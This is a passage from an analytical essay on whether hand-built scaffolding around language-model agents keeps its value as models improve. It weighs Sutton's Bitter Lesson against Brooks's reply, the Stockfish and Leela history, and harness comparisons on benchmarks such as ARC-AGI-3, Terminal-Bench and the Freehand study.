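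There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the harness claim. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) consider a model that can answer only whether a direct step leads from one point to another. A harness can query the model repeatedly and keep a list of the points reached to find out whether any route leads from the start to the finish. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, they prove that a model of fixed depth and reasonable size can't always answer the route question by itself, even with a short chain of reasoning.

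Gai and colleagues found a similar gap on competition mathematics. A small model in a harness that made 85 calls solved 43.6% of the problems. When they trained the same model on records of those runs and let it answer in a single pass, it levelled off near 36%. A model a little over twice the size closed the gap. So a larger model can do in a single pass what a smaller one needed a harness to do, much as Sutton would expect, but a developer could then put a harness around the larger model too. This harness also contained no knowledge of mathematics. It generated solutions and combined them, a method developers could use for any task.

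### Measuring the structure gain

A measurement helps to separate these claims. For a model *m*, the structure gain is:

*G*(*m*) = score with the structure − score under a minimal harness, at equal inference spending

The last condition means that if the structured version makes forty model calls per invoice, the minimal version gets the same computation budget for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Without this condition, *G* would include the benefit of the extra computation. For example, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that supplied procedures still make a difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong recent model, but lists the amount of inference, and where the agent uses it, as one possible explanation.

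Suppose a developer tests one written procedure for invoices with three successive models. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Minimal harness | With the procedure | *G* | Failures per 100 tasks | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 65 | 25 | 60 → 35 | down 42% |
| Middling | 70 | 78 | 8 | 30 → 22 | down 27% |
| Strong | 90 | 88 | −2 | 10 → 12 | up 20% |

*G* falls from 25 to 8 to −2, as the Bitter Lesson would predict, but some fall is unavoidable because a model that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points. A procedure that removed 40% of every model's failures would raise the three scores to 64, 82 and 94, so *G* would fall from 24 to 12 to 4 even though the procedure was equally effective each time. The last column accounts for this ceiling by measuring the change as a share of the model's original failures. That share also gets worse with each model, so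 the procedure is losing its value.

The two measures, points gained and share of failures removed, can rank real models differently. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for a type of job. In the same harness, skills raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 51.5% to 67.3% and the weaker MiniMax M2.7's from 18.1% to 34.9%. The weaker model gained one percentage point more, but skills removed 32.6% of the stronger model's failures and only 20.5% of the weaker model's.

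The scoring rule also matters, because a gain that looks even across models on one scale can grow with the model's strength on another. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a list of requirements. Skills raised the share of requirements that each model met by similar amounts, between 5.1 and 7.4 points. But the share of tasks on which a model met every requirement rose by 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and only 5.8 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This can happen because the same gain on each requirement adds more fully completed tasks when a model starts from a higher score. If a task has ten independent requirements, a rise from 80% to 86% on each raises the chance of meeting all ten from 11% to 22%, while a rise from 90% to 96% raises it from 35% to 66%.

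Chance could also easily explain the strong model's loss of two points, since the test had 100 tasks and ran each one once. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed records from SkillsBench, which has at most three runs of each task per model and condition. A skill can't appear to do harm on a task the model fails every time without it, or to help on one the model passes every time. Stronger models pass more often without the skill, so they have more room for apparent losses and less for apparent gains, whatever the skill does.

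Zhang and Long then picked out the cases in which a model had scored at least 80% without the skill. The skill seemed to lower scores by 20.8 points in the runs used to pick these cases, but by only 0.1 points in runs kept aside. Much of the apparent harm came from selecting cases in which the model had been lucky without the skill, so a developer who removes structure after three good runs may be misled by the same kind of luck.

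Their audit also found gains that a stronger model wouldn't remove. One task calls for a distance accurate to ten metres but doesn't name the map projection, and only the skill names the projection that the scoring program requires. Three tasks with similar gaps in their instructions accounted for 17% of the total gain. If *G* stays high, the structure may only be supplying missing facts, so a developer should measure the gains from facts and procedures separately.

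With those precautions, *G* can count against the solution claim. It would do so if a written procedure kept removing as large a share of failures through several model generations, while the models still had plenty of room to improve. One generation wouldn't be enough, since Sutton allows for short-term gains.

The harness claim is easier to refute, because any structure beyond the minimal harness that keeps a positive *G* for the strongest models would refute it. A fact such as a company's price tolerance should already be enough.

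*G* alone can't test the research claim, because the claim compares structure with progress in general methods. In the example, the middling model scores 70 without the procedure, which beats the weak model with it, and this would be true even if *G* always stayed at 25. The strong model without the procedure also beats the middling model with it. The research claim would be weakened if older models with domain-specific structure kept beating newer models without it over many generations.

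### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), which argues that machine learning moves human work elsewhere and that people then forget to count it. Someone has to design the network, choose how to train it, and collect and label the examples. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without this work.

Brooks's first example is convolution, which means a vision network doesn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that learning this from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also thought that networks performed worse because they lacked built-in colour constancy, the human ability to recognise a colour in different light. One network misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He said that people don't make this mistake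 because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

Within two years, researchers had removed the convolution. *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* describes the Vision Transformer of 2020, which lets every patch of an image influence every other and has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most. It achieved the best results of its time, but only after training on more than 300 million images. Brooks was right that doing without the assumption would take a lot of data, but if he thought vision systems would always need it, he was wrong.

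Brooks's point that human work gets relocated applies well to LLM applications. Writing Ramp's test for a correct file, for example, still counts as human work. But it is much less work than writing the converters, because one test covers every card provider and each converter covers only one. Sutton also doesn't say that human ingenuity becomes unnecessary, since people have to design his meta-methods too. So Brooks's argument is strong against the slogan that more computation always wins, but weaker against Sutton's claim about research.

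Brooks would replace Sutton's lesson with a rule to consider the total cost of any solution, including the energy. He notes that self-driving cars need about 2,500 watts for their computing, while a human brain needs 20. He also expected less help from Moore's law in future, and quoted chip designers who saw the doubling time for computation on one chip stretching from one year to twenty. Sutton's argument depends on the price of computation, though, and Chung's estimate implies that the same money buys twice as much computation every 18 months. But by Brooks's rule the structure gain is incomplete, because it compares systems at equal inference spending and leaves out the engineer's salary, which may be the largest cost of a hand-built harness.

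### Stockfish and Leela

Breunig cites the chess program Stockfish as a case where computation wasn't the main thing. Its rival, Leela Chess Zero, learned by playing at enormous scale, starting with only the rules of chess. Leela was ahead in 2020, as reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. According to Breunig, Stockfish searched very well but judged positions badly because it relied on rules people had written. Its developers then used Leela's deep learning techniques to train a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, and put it inside Stockfish's search. Stockfish overtook Leela and can run on a phone. Breunig concludes that the developers won by rejecting the idea that bigger is better.

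He is right about who won. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish scored 57.5 out of 100 against Leela in the final of a leading competition for chess programs. It was Stockfish's eleventh title in a row. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won again the next season, against a program called Reckless.

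The network's origin differs from Breunig's account. Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, explains that the design came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela's contribution came later, when billions of positions from the Leela project were used to train Stockfish 14, released in July 2021.

How the network learned matters more for Sutton's argument. Stockfish's developers trained it on millions of positions, each with an evaluation from a search of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate the result of such a search in less time, and Stockfish used those estimates to search further. In 60,000 test games, the new version took 63% of the points against the old one. Sutton recommends search and learning, and in Stockfish each made the other more useful.

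The hand-written evaluation stayed in the program for another three years. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' reasons for deleting it. They thought it was probably the best of its kind, but it made up about a quarter of the code and added only about 2 points on the Elo chess rating scale, which is an expected score of about 50.3% against an otherwise equal opponent. By then the program used it only for nearly decided positions, where it was less accurate than the network but faster. The developers expected this small benefit to shrink in games with more thinking time.

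The Chessprogramming wiki dates the removal of the hand-written evaluation to Stockfish 16, released in June 2023, but this seems slightly too early. The build notice *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) places the change in July, and the first official release without the hand-written evaluation was *Stockfish 16.1* (2024), in February 2024. In that release, Stockfish's developers also added a second, smaller network to judge easily decided positions, which had been the hand-written evaluation's last job.

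Stockfish is therefore good evidence for the solution claim, though it contradicts the cruder belief that the largest network always wins. When a program has a fixed time for each move, a network that runs a hundred times faster lets it examine roughly a hundred times as many positions, and this can help more than judging each position better. The network's design still uses some human knowledge of chess. A move changes only a few squares, so the program updates only the affected part of its calculation. This knowledge makes the calculation faster, but the program no longer uses human knowledge of what makes a position good.

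Stockfish counts against Sutton's remark to Patel that people who start with human knowledge get locked in. Its developers started with hand-written rules and switched to a learned version when it did better, and Stockfish remained the top engine. It must have helped that they could test which version was better by playing tens of thousands of games.

### Cranmer on symmetries

Stockfish's developers could replace its rules for judging a position because the rules were only approximately right. Some knowledge is exact, and in physics a network may fail without it. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which studies quantum fields by calculating them on a grid of points. Cranmer says that some problems there are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable when people build in the symmetries, the changes that leave the physics the same. He thinks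 a network without the symmetries built in needs much more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more.

A toy example shows where an exponential could come from. Suppose a physical state has a nonzero number at each of 20 points, and reversing the sign of any of them makes no physical difference. Each state then has 2²⁰ equivalent descriptions, or about a million. With 40 points, it would have about a trillion. A network with the symmetry built in treats all of these descriptions as one case, while an ordinary network has to learn from examples that they are equivalent.

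This contradicts Sutton, who names symmetries among the things people should not build in. The DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, whom Nielsen also quotes, agrees with Cranmer and adds protein folding and computer graphics as fields where such knowledge has helped. Rezende suggests that the Bitter Lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express in mathematics. A chess player's feeling for a good position fits that description better than a law of physics does.

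To tell the two apart, a commenter on Brooks's post usefully suggests encoding knowledge so that it excludes incorrect solutions but not correct ones. An exact symmetry does this, and so does a check that an invoice's subtotal and tax add up to its total, if it allows for a cent of rounding. An instruction to compare the goods receipt before the tax doesn't, because it excludes other sequences that may work as well or better. A strong model may eventually stop making mistakes in addition, which would make the check redundant, but the check won't have prevented the model from finding a better way to do the job.

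## How much does structure add when the model stays the same?

Several research groups have run the same model with different structure around it, and the scores differed by anywhere from zero to almost 30 points out of 100. Most of the studies varied only general structure, such as how a harness handles files, errors and long conversations, so they mainly test the claim that a strong model needs almost nothing around it. A few varied domain-specific structure, which is closer to what Sutton had in mind. Hardly any kept inference spending equal, as the structure gain requires, so several of the largest differences are hard to interpret.

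### Structure for one kind of task

The most informative test of domain-specific structure uses ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual puzzle games whose rules players must work out by playing. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Sergey Rodionov compared four related agents on the 25 public games. All four run on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents score higher by completing more levels and using fewer actions to complete them.

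The first agent is general. It has a shell, a file system, a description of how to operate the games, and an instruction to continue until it has finished. It also attempted mazes and ordinary command-line work without any changes. The second agent differs in one instruction, which is to stop and report back whenever it meets a problem or is unsure how to proceed. A script then resumes the conversation, repeats the goal and suggests rereading the description, but nobody answers the report. This instruction is also general structure, because it contains nothing about puzzles.

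The third agent adds one piece of domain-specific structure, a script that resets the game after a failed attempt. The player has to reset the game before trying the level again. Every agent is given this rule in the description, but the third agent's prompt forbids the model to do the reset itself. The fourth agent, which comes from Rodionov's earlier work on these games, has scripted resets too. It also sorts the observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, and uses a more structured series of prompts.

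The table gives the average scores, with the number of weighted tokens used for inference, in millions, in brackets. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An output token counts as one and a new input token as a sixth. Input tokens that the provider has already stored count for much less.

| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With stop-and-report | With scripted resets as well | Organised for ARC-AGI-3 |
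|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

The new instruction raised the score by between 1.37 and 7.29 points. It also helped in seven of the eight maze comparisons but made little difference to the command-line work. Scripted resets then closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent.

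This is a little surprising, because the specialised agents had no information about the games that the general agent lacked. The general agent's instructions included the rule about resets, and it was free to organise its notes in any way. The scripted rule isn't ideal either, since a player who recognises a hopeless attempt could save actions by resetting early. So a prescribed procedure can add several points even when the model already has everything it needs to devise the procedure itself. Rodionov tested the specialised agent's other features only together, so it is unclear which of them produced the rest of the gain.

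The cost rose too. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent used almost seven times as much inference as the general one.

Microsoft researchers designed the diagnostic system MAI-DxO with physicians, and it contains more professional knowledge. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tests it on simulated cases in which the doctor, human or machine, asks questions and orders tests one step at a time while the medical costs add up. The system makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the favourite diagnosis, one objects to needless expense, and one checks the panel's work. The panel then agrees on the next question or test, or commits to a diagnosis.

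To find out what the panel adds, we need to compare it with the same model working alone. Most of the attention, though, has gone to the comparison with human doctors. Microsoft published a later version of the study in *Science* in October 2026, and Microsoft AI's post *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials.

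The 2025 paper compares OpenAI's model o3 with and without the panel. By itself, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an estimated medical cost of $7,850 per case. With the panel, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly for $2,397 per case, or 85.5% for $7,184 when the system spent more. So the panel could save about 70% of the medical costs at roughly the same accuracy, or remove about a third of the wrong diagnoses at slightly lower cost. Both gains are valuable, but o3 alone already accounted for nearly all of MAI-DxO's lead in accuracy over the study's physicians, who were right about a quarter as often.

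The average gain across models from several providers was 11 points. As with o3, the costs in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* cover medical care but not running the model. Five doctors presumably produce more text than one, so some of the gain may come from extra inference. Some of the panel's habits aren't specific to medicine. For example, an auditor would also benefit from a colleague who looks for contrary evidence.

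In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, using models from 2025 and earlier, between a generalist harness they built and existing harnesses made for particular benchmarks. The specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the computations in a research paper, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where it has to fix reported faults in real software. The structure in the CORE-Bench harness is clearly domain-specific, since the prompts explain how to reproduce a paper. The SWE-bench harness, however, is mostly a set of commands for editing code, which would be useful for many programming tasks.

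The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so it might have done better with a larger budget. But when Kapoor and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21, so it is not clear that more inference would have closed the gap.

A third benchmark, which simulates an airline's customer service, had a specialised harness with worked examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results after discovering that the examples included actual tasks from the test. This is a particular danger with domain-specific structure, because a harness fitted closely to a task can raise the score by encoding either a good method or some of the answers.

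### Swapping one harness for another

Replacing a whole harness changes many parts at once, but nearly all the parts in the usual coding harnesses are general. The results of such swaps vary widely.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday jobs on the live web, such as comparing products or planning a trip. It ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, in four harnesses. The model passed 32.47% of the tasks in Codex, two and a half times the 12.99% it passed in Qwen Code. It passed 22.08% in Goose and 20.78% in Pi.

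However, Luna ran at high reasoning effort in Codex and at medium effort in the other three. The study's results for a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, suggest that the effort setting matters. In Codex, GPT-6 Sol passed 28.57% of the tasks at medium effort and 38.96% at high effort, a gap about as large as Luna's lead in Codex over Goose. In Qwen Code, where Luna did worst, GPT-6 Sol passed 32.47% at medium effort, more than it passed in Codex at the same setting.

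The effort setting can't explain why Luna did worse in Qwen Code than in Goose, since both used medium. But the gap is only seven tasks, each run once, and it depends on the pass mark. A task passes if the work earns at least 85% of the available marks and no part of it is very poor. If the pass mark is 75%, Luna passes 30 tasks in Goose, 30 in Pi and 29 in Qwen Code. At 90%, Codex goes from first place to one task behind Goose and Pi. Huang and colleagues are right that the harness can matter when the model stays the same, but the gap of almost 20 points between Codex and Qwen Code is not a reliable estimate of how much.

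In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even wider range. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a collection of hard command-line jobs.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's own) | 49% | not tested |
| Codex (OpenAI's own) | not tested | 56% |
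| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
| Pi | 30% | 60% |

Pi is a minimal harness with four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and running commands. It scored lowest of the harnesses with Claude Opus 5, at 0.30 against 0.57 for OpenHands, and highest with GPT-6 Astra. A researcher who tested only Claude would have concluded that general structure adds as much as 27 points, while one who tested only GPT-6 Astra would have concluded that the fuller harnesses lower scores.

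Other harness swaps changed scores very little. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 long research and engineering tasks, with 2 to 12 hours for each. The models ran in Claude Code, in their developers' own harnesses and in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Each model attempted every task three times. The choice of harness changed no model's best-of-three score by more than 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the three attempts varied slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, so a good harness mainly made the model more consistent. The three models finished in the same order in every harness. None of these harnesses is minimal, though, so we can't tell from this result how the models would have done with only a shell.

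In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) used mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a shell. Their agents worked through chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The main experiment covered 280 chains. On 58 of them, the researchers also ran four models in three other harnesses, Codex, OpenHands and Pi. No model completed more chains in any of these than in mini-swe-agent. Across the twelve comparisons, completion rates were 0 to 29.3 points lower than in mini-swe-agent, and five of the differences were too large to attribute to chance.

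Claude Opus 5.5, for example, completed 39 chains in mini-swe-agent and between 31 and 35 in the other harnesses. The small model GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest losses, and it broke working code far more often in the fuller harnesses. But a chain counts as complete if all the tests pass at the end, even if the agent made mistakes along the way and repaired them. If we count only chains without mistakes, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 29 in mini-swe-agent and 27, 29 and 30 in the others, which is practically the same. The harnesses also had little chance to use their features for managing long conversations, because every request started a new conversation. The experiment is good evidence that a fuller harness doesn't necessarily help with programming, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

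### Removing one part at a time

An ablation can show which part of a harness makes the difference. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small coding harness with three general parts that they could change separately. Context management shortens the record of earlier steps when it is about to exceed the model's context window. Planning makes the model write a plan and shows it the current version at each turn. The tool set has separate functions for reading, editing and searching files, which the model would otherwise do through a shell.

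The researchers tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all weaker than the leading models of 2026. The table shows the percentage of 500 real software bugs that each model fixed, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Harness | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 25.2 ($0.09) | 44.0 ($0.34) | 65.8 ($2.33) | 68.6 ($3.14) |
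| No planning | 13.6 ($0.02) | 46.6 ($0.25) | 67.8 ($3.31) | 69.0 ($4.65) |
| Shell instead of tools | 10.2 ($0.03) | 42.4 ($0.35) | 69.4 ($1.11) | 45.4 ($1.72) |
| No context management | 24.8 ($0.09) | 40.2 ($0.25) | 59.8 ($2.08) | 67.4 ($3.27) |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's score. The other three models scored slightly better without it, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Planning still cut the cost by about 30% for Mistral and the largest Nemotron, mostly because they repeated fewer checks after finishing an edit.

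The special tools helped the smallest model a lot, but the largest Nemotron did slightly better with only a shell, at less than half the cost. Mistral scored 23 points lower with only a shell. But on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it mostly used the shell even when it had the special tools, removing them raised its score by almost 7 points.

Context management seems fairly unimportant in the table, where the models could take in 128,000 tokens. When Fan and colleagues reduced the limit to 32,000, the average score was 35.7 points higher with context management than without it. At that limit, 79% of the runs without it ended early because the record no longer fitted. The benefit of context management therefore depends heavily on how much text the model can take in. The researchers also tried a tool for retrieving material that the harness had removed from the record, but the models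 rarely used it and it didn't improve accuracy.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models. Claude Opus 5's scores varied by 27 points on Terminal-Bench 4 depending on the harness, but by about 11 points on each of the other two benchmarks. Those two give partial credit, while Terminal-Bench 4 gives no credit for a nearly finished task, so one small fault in a harness can make the whole task fail. On EverydayBench, a result in the wrong format scores zero, however good its content is.

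The tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* are more forgiving. The agent starts from a working but slow or inaccurate solution and can spend hours improving it, with a score after each attempt. A clumsy harness may waste some attempts, but the agent can still reach a good solution in another. This probably explains why the best scores hardly differed between harnesses while the averages differed somewhat more.

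The lack of a default time limit on commands explains a surprising share of the failures in Pi. Most harnesses interrupt a command that runs too long and tell the model. Pi does so only if the model sets a limit. In *Finding the Right Fit*, 34 runs in Pi ended with a command that never returned. In one task, which was to move some text in an image, the model Kimi K3 wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the line that closes the program. In Pi, the agent waited until the task's 40 minutes ran out. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after five minutes. Kimi then identified the mistake, found that GIMP had already saved the image, and passed.

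Pi has no default time limit on shell commands. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its shell commands in Pi, which helps explain why Pi suited it. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, where Pi also lacked a default limit, four chains stalled for over two hours in a single command. A default time limit takes very little code and contains no knowledge of any task. When a minimal harness does badly because it lacks one, this shows that general structure matters, but it doesn't justify writing down how to do the job.

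Training may also fit a model to a particular harness. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the smallest Nemotron often tried to call file tools that the shell-only harness didn't have. Two thirds of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended this way. Part of the tools' apparent benefit is therefore the harm done by removing something the model had learned to rely on. Kimi K3 had a similar problem with OpenHands. It kept leaving out a required part of the editing command, and OpenHands stopped 48 of its runs for repeating the same failed action. It avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

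Li and colleagues cite a more direct test from a project called Polar, which trained one model further through several existing harnesses. The model improved by 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's developer, probably because it already worked well there. But a company's own harness isn't always the best for its model. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

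### Unequal inference spending

A harness can raise a model's score simply by making it think for longer. When Huang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Sol's reasoning effort in Codex from the lowest setting to the highest, the pass rate rose from 29.87% to 45.45% and the cost per task increased fivefold. If a new harness had caused the same extra reasoning, its developer might have credited the improvement to better design.

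Even at the same effort setting, such as "high", the model may do different amounts of reasoning in different harnesses, and one harness may call the model much more often than another. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra made 2,560 calls in Pi and 11,879 in the DeepSeek Harness.

But higher spending doesn't always produce a higher score. GPT-6 Astra did worse in the DeepSeek Harness, where all those calls cost $19.94 per task, than in Pi, where the cost was $4.66. When the cheaper version scores higher, extra inference can't be the reason. The largest Nemotron's success with only a shell is another such case, and both favour less structure. The clearest of the cases for more structure shows only a small gain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, context management raised Mistral's score from 34.8% to 37.1%, or by two tasks, while the cost fell from $3.32 to $2.22.

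Results are harder to compare when the structured version scores higher but also uses more tokens, as in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment. The agents in that experiment ran at several effort settings, so we can roughly correct for the difference by comparing runs with similar scores. With GPT-5.5, the specialised agent scored 53.2 at high effort and used 64.1 million weighted tokens, while the general agent with the stop-and-report instruction scored 52.4 at extra high effort and used 20.2 million. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the specialised agent scored 92.2 at extra high effort with 27.0 million, and the general agent scored 91.0 at maximum effort with 18.0 million. In both cases, a developer could have got almost the same score with fewer tokens by leaving out the domain-specific structure and turning up the effort.

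At the highest setting tested for each model, the specialised agent still scored higher, by 18.8 points with GPT-5.5 and by 6.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov's results therefore show that domain-specific structure raised the best score each model reached. They don't establish that structure helps at equal spending, because the general agent spent less in both cases and we don't know how it would have scored if it had spent as much.

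Adjusting for cost afterwards can also mislead, because an agent that gets further in a game plays more levels, and each level adds to the cost of inference. It would be better to set several budgets in advance, stop every agent at each one, and compare their scores.

Cuadron and Gupta came close to this in a separate experiment on repairing mistakes. The hidden tests in their benchmark came from the projects' own developers and encode what each request was supposed to achieve. When an agent's work failed these tests, the researchers told the agent so and let it try again. If the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of the failures in one round. If it said only that verification had failed, Claude repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% in up to four. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 37.1% in one round with the names and 14.4% in up to four rounds without them. Agents given the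 test names broke other tests more often, in about 12% of rounds. But the agents with less domain knowledge did worse even with more attempts, so extra inference can't explain the benefit of knowing which tests had failed.

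## Does the gain from structure shrink as models get stronger?

A harness that adds ten points to today's model may add nothing to next year's, and the solution claim depends on whether this happens. Testing it requires varying the strength of the model as well as the harness. In studies that do this, the gain often shrinks as models get stronger, and sometimes becomes a loss. But the decline isn't steady, because weak models can't always use the added structure. Some structure made for one kind of task has also remained useful as models improved.

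### Two early cases

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) describes how OpenAI prepared its model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI trained the model further on programming and added a procedure designed for the contest. The procedure split each problem into its scored subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then ran the programs on test inputs that the model had also written, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked them, and submitted 50, the most the rules allowed. This system, called o1-ioi, scored 213 points, near the middle of the human contestants. On the contest site Codeforces, similar strategies raised its rating from 1807 to 2214.

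The later model o3 had no such procedure. OpenAI sampled about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most reasoning. On the same olympiad problems o3 scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal, and its Codeforces rating was 2724. It had also learned to do some of the checking itself, and for some problems it first wrote a slow, simple program and compared its outputs with those of a faster one.

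This supports the research claim, since a newer general model without the strategies beat an older model with them. It doesn't show how much the strategies would improve o3's results, because that would require also running o3 with them.

Nori and colleagues came closer to measuring that in *From Medprompt to o1* (November 2024). Medprompt, a method Microsoft researchers had developed for GPT-4, finds solved exam questions similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt with worked reasoning. It then asks the model several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 with Medprompt answered about 90% of the questions correctly in MedQA, a set in the style of American medical licensing exams. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, got 96% with a plain prompt.

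The researchers then tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Worked examples, which show the model how to reason, now lowered its performance. Voting over repeated answers, which uses more computation, still helped but was expensive.

### Freehand

*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, tested a similar change on some of the strongest models of late 2026. Its harness gives the model a shell, its own memory and a meter, and leaves every other decision to the model.

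The developers of most harnesses make many decisions before the model sees the task. *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Codex starts a session with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools, and Claude Code with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools. Codex also automatically summarises the record of the session when the record fills 90% of the available space.

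Freehand starts with a prompt of about 200 words that describes the environment but prescribes no workflow. The model's only tool is the shell. It sets a time limit for each command and can leave a slow job running in the background. The session record is a file that the model can edit from the shell, so it can delete parts that are no longer useful. After every turn, the harness displays the size of the record, the tokens used, the money spent and the time elapsed.

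The comparison covered 11 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and the five benchmarks included hard command-line jobs and work on a desktop computer. Each pairing tested Freehand against the harness made by the model's own developer (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). Freehand scored higher in all 11, by 5.1 points on average, and cost 49% less. If the harnesses were equally good and the results were independent, Freehand would score higher in all 11 about once in 2,000 attempts.

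The widest margin came on the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.1, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand at $3.96 per task and 68.3% in Codex at $14.94. Across all settings, Faisal gives average costs of $3.23 and $6.70 per task, a saving of 52%, so the 49% is probably an average of the savings in the separate settings. In a rerun under matched conditions, the other harnesses took 17% to 62% longer than Freehand.

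Freehand used less inference, so extra inference can't explain its lead. This makes the result better evidence than most of the harness comparisons that favour more structure.

With lower-tier models, the developers' own harnesses scored higher instead. *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of secondary reports and the project's documentation, puts the difference at 5 to 7 points. If Freehand counts as the minimal harness, the structure in the developers' harnesses raises a weaker model's score by roughly 6 points and lowers a frontier model's by about 5. Zeng and colleagues describe the usual presets as a crutch for weaker models and a cage for frontier ones.

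Time limits may explain part of the reversal. A harness that lets the model set its own time limits can help a model that sets them well, as GPT-6 Astra did in Pi, and harm one that fails to set them, like Kimi K3.

However, Freehand also beat the minimal harness Pi, and a harness that offered only a shell but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits. Some of its lead may therefore come from what it adds, such as the meter and the editable record, and not only from what it removes. Both additions are general structure. The result is much stronger evidence against prescribing a method than against supplying facts, such as a company's price tolerance.

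### Looking for the same reversal elsewhere

Three days after the paper appeared, *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) described a one-evening test at Workloft that compared two harnesses. The prescriptive one required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify in that order, gave it four tools, and stopped every command after 20 seconds. The other copied Freehand's main features. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 each attempted eight tasks twice in each harness, 64 runs in total.

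Both models passed all 56 runs of the seven ordinary tasks, whichever harness they used, though the minimal harness was 13% to 17% cheaper. For the eighth task, the testers chose a 35-second software build because it would exceed the 20-second limit. The models passed one of four attempts with the prescriptive harness and all four with the minimal one.

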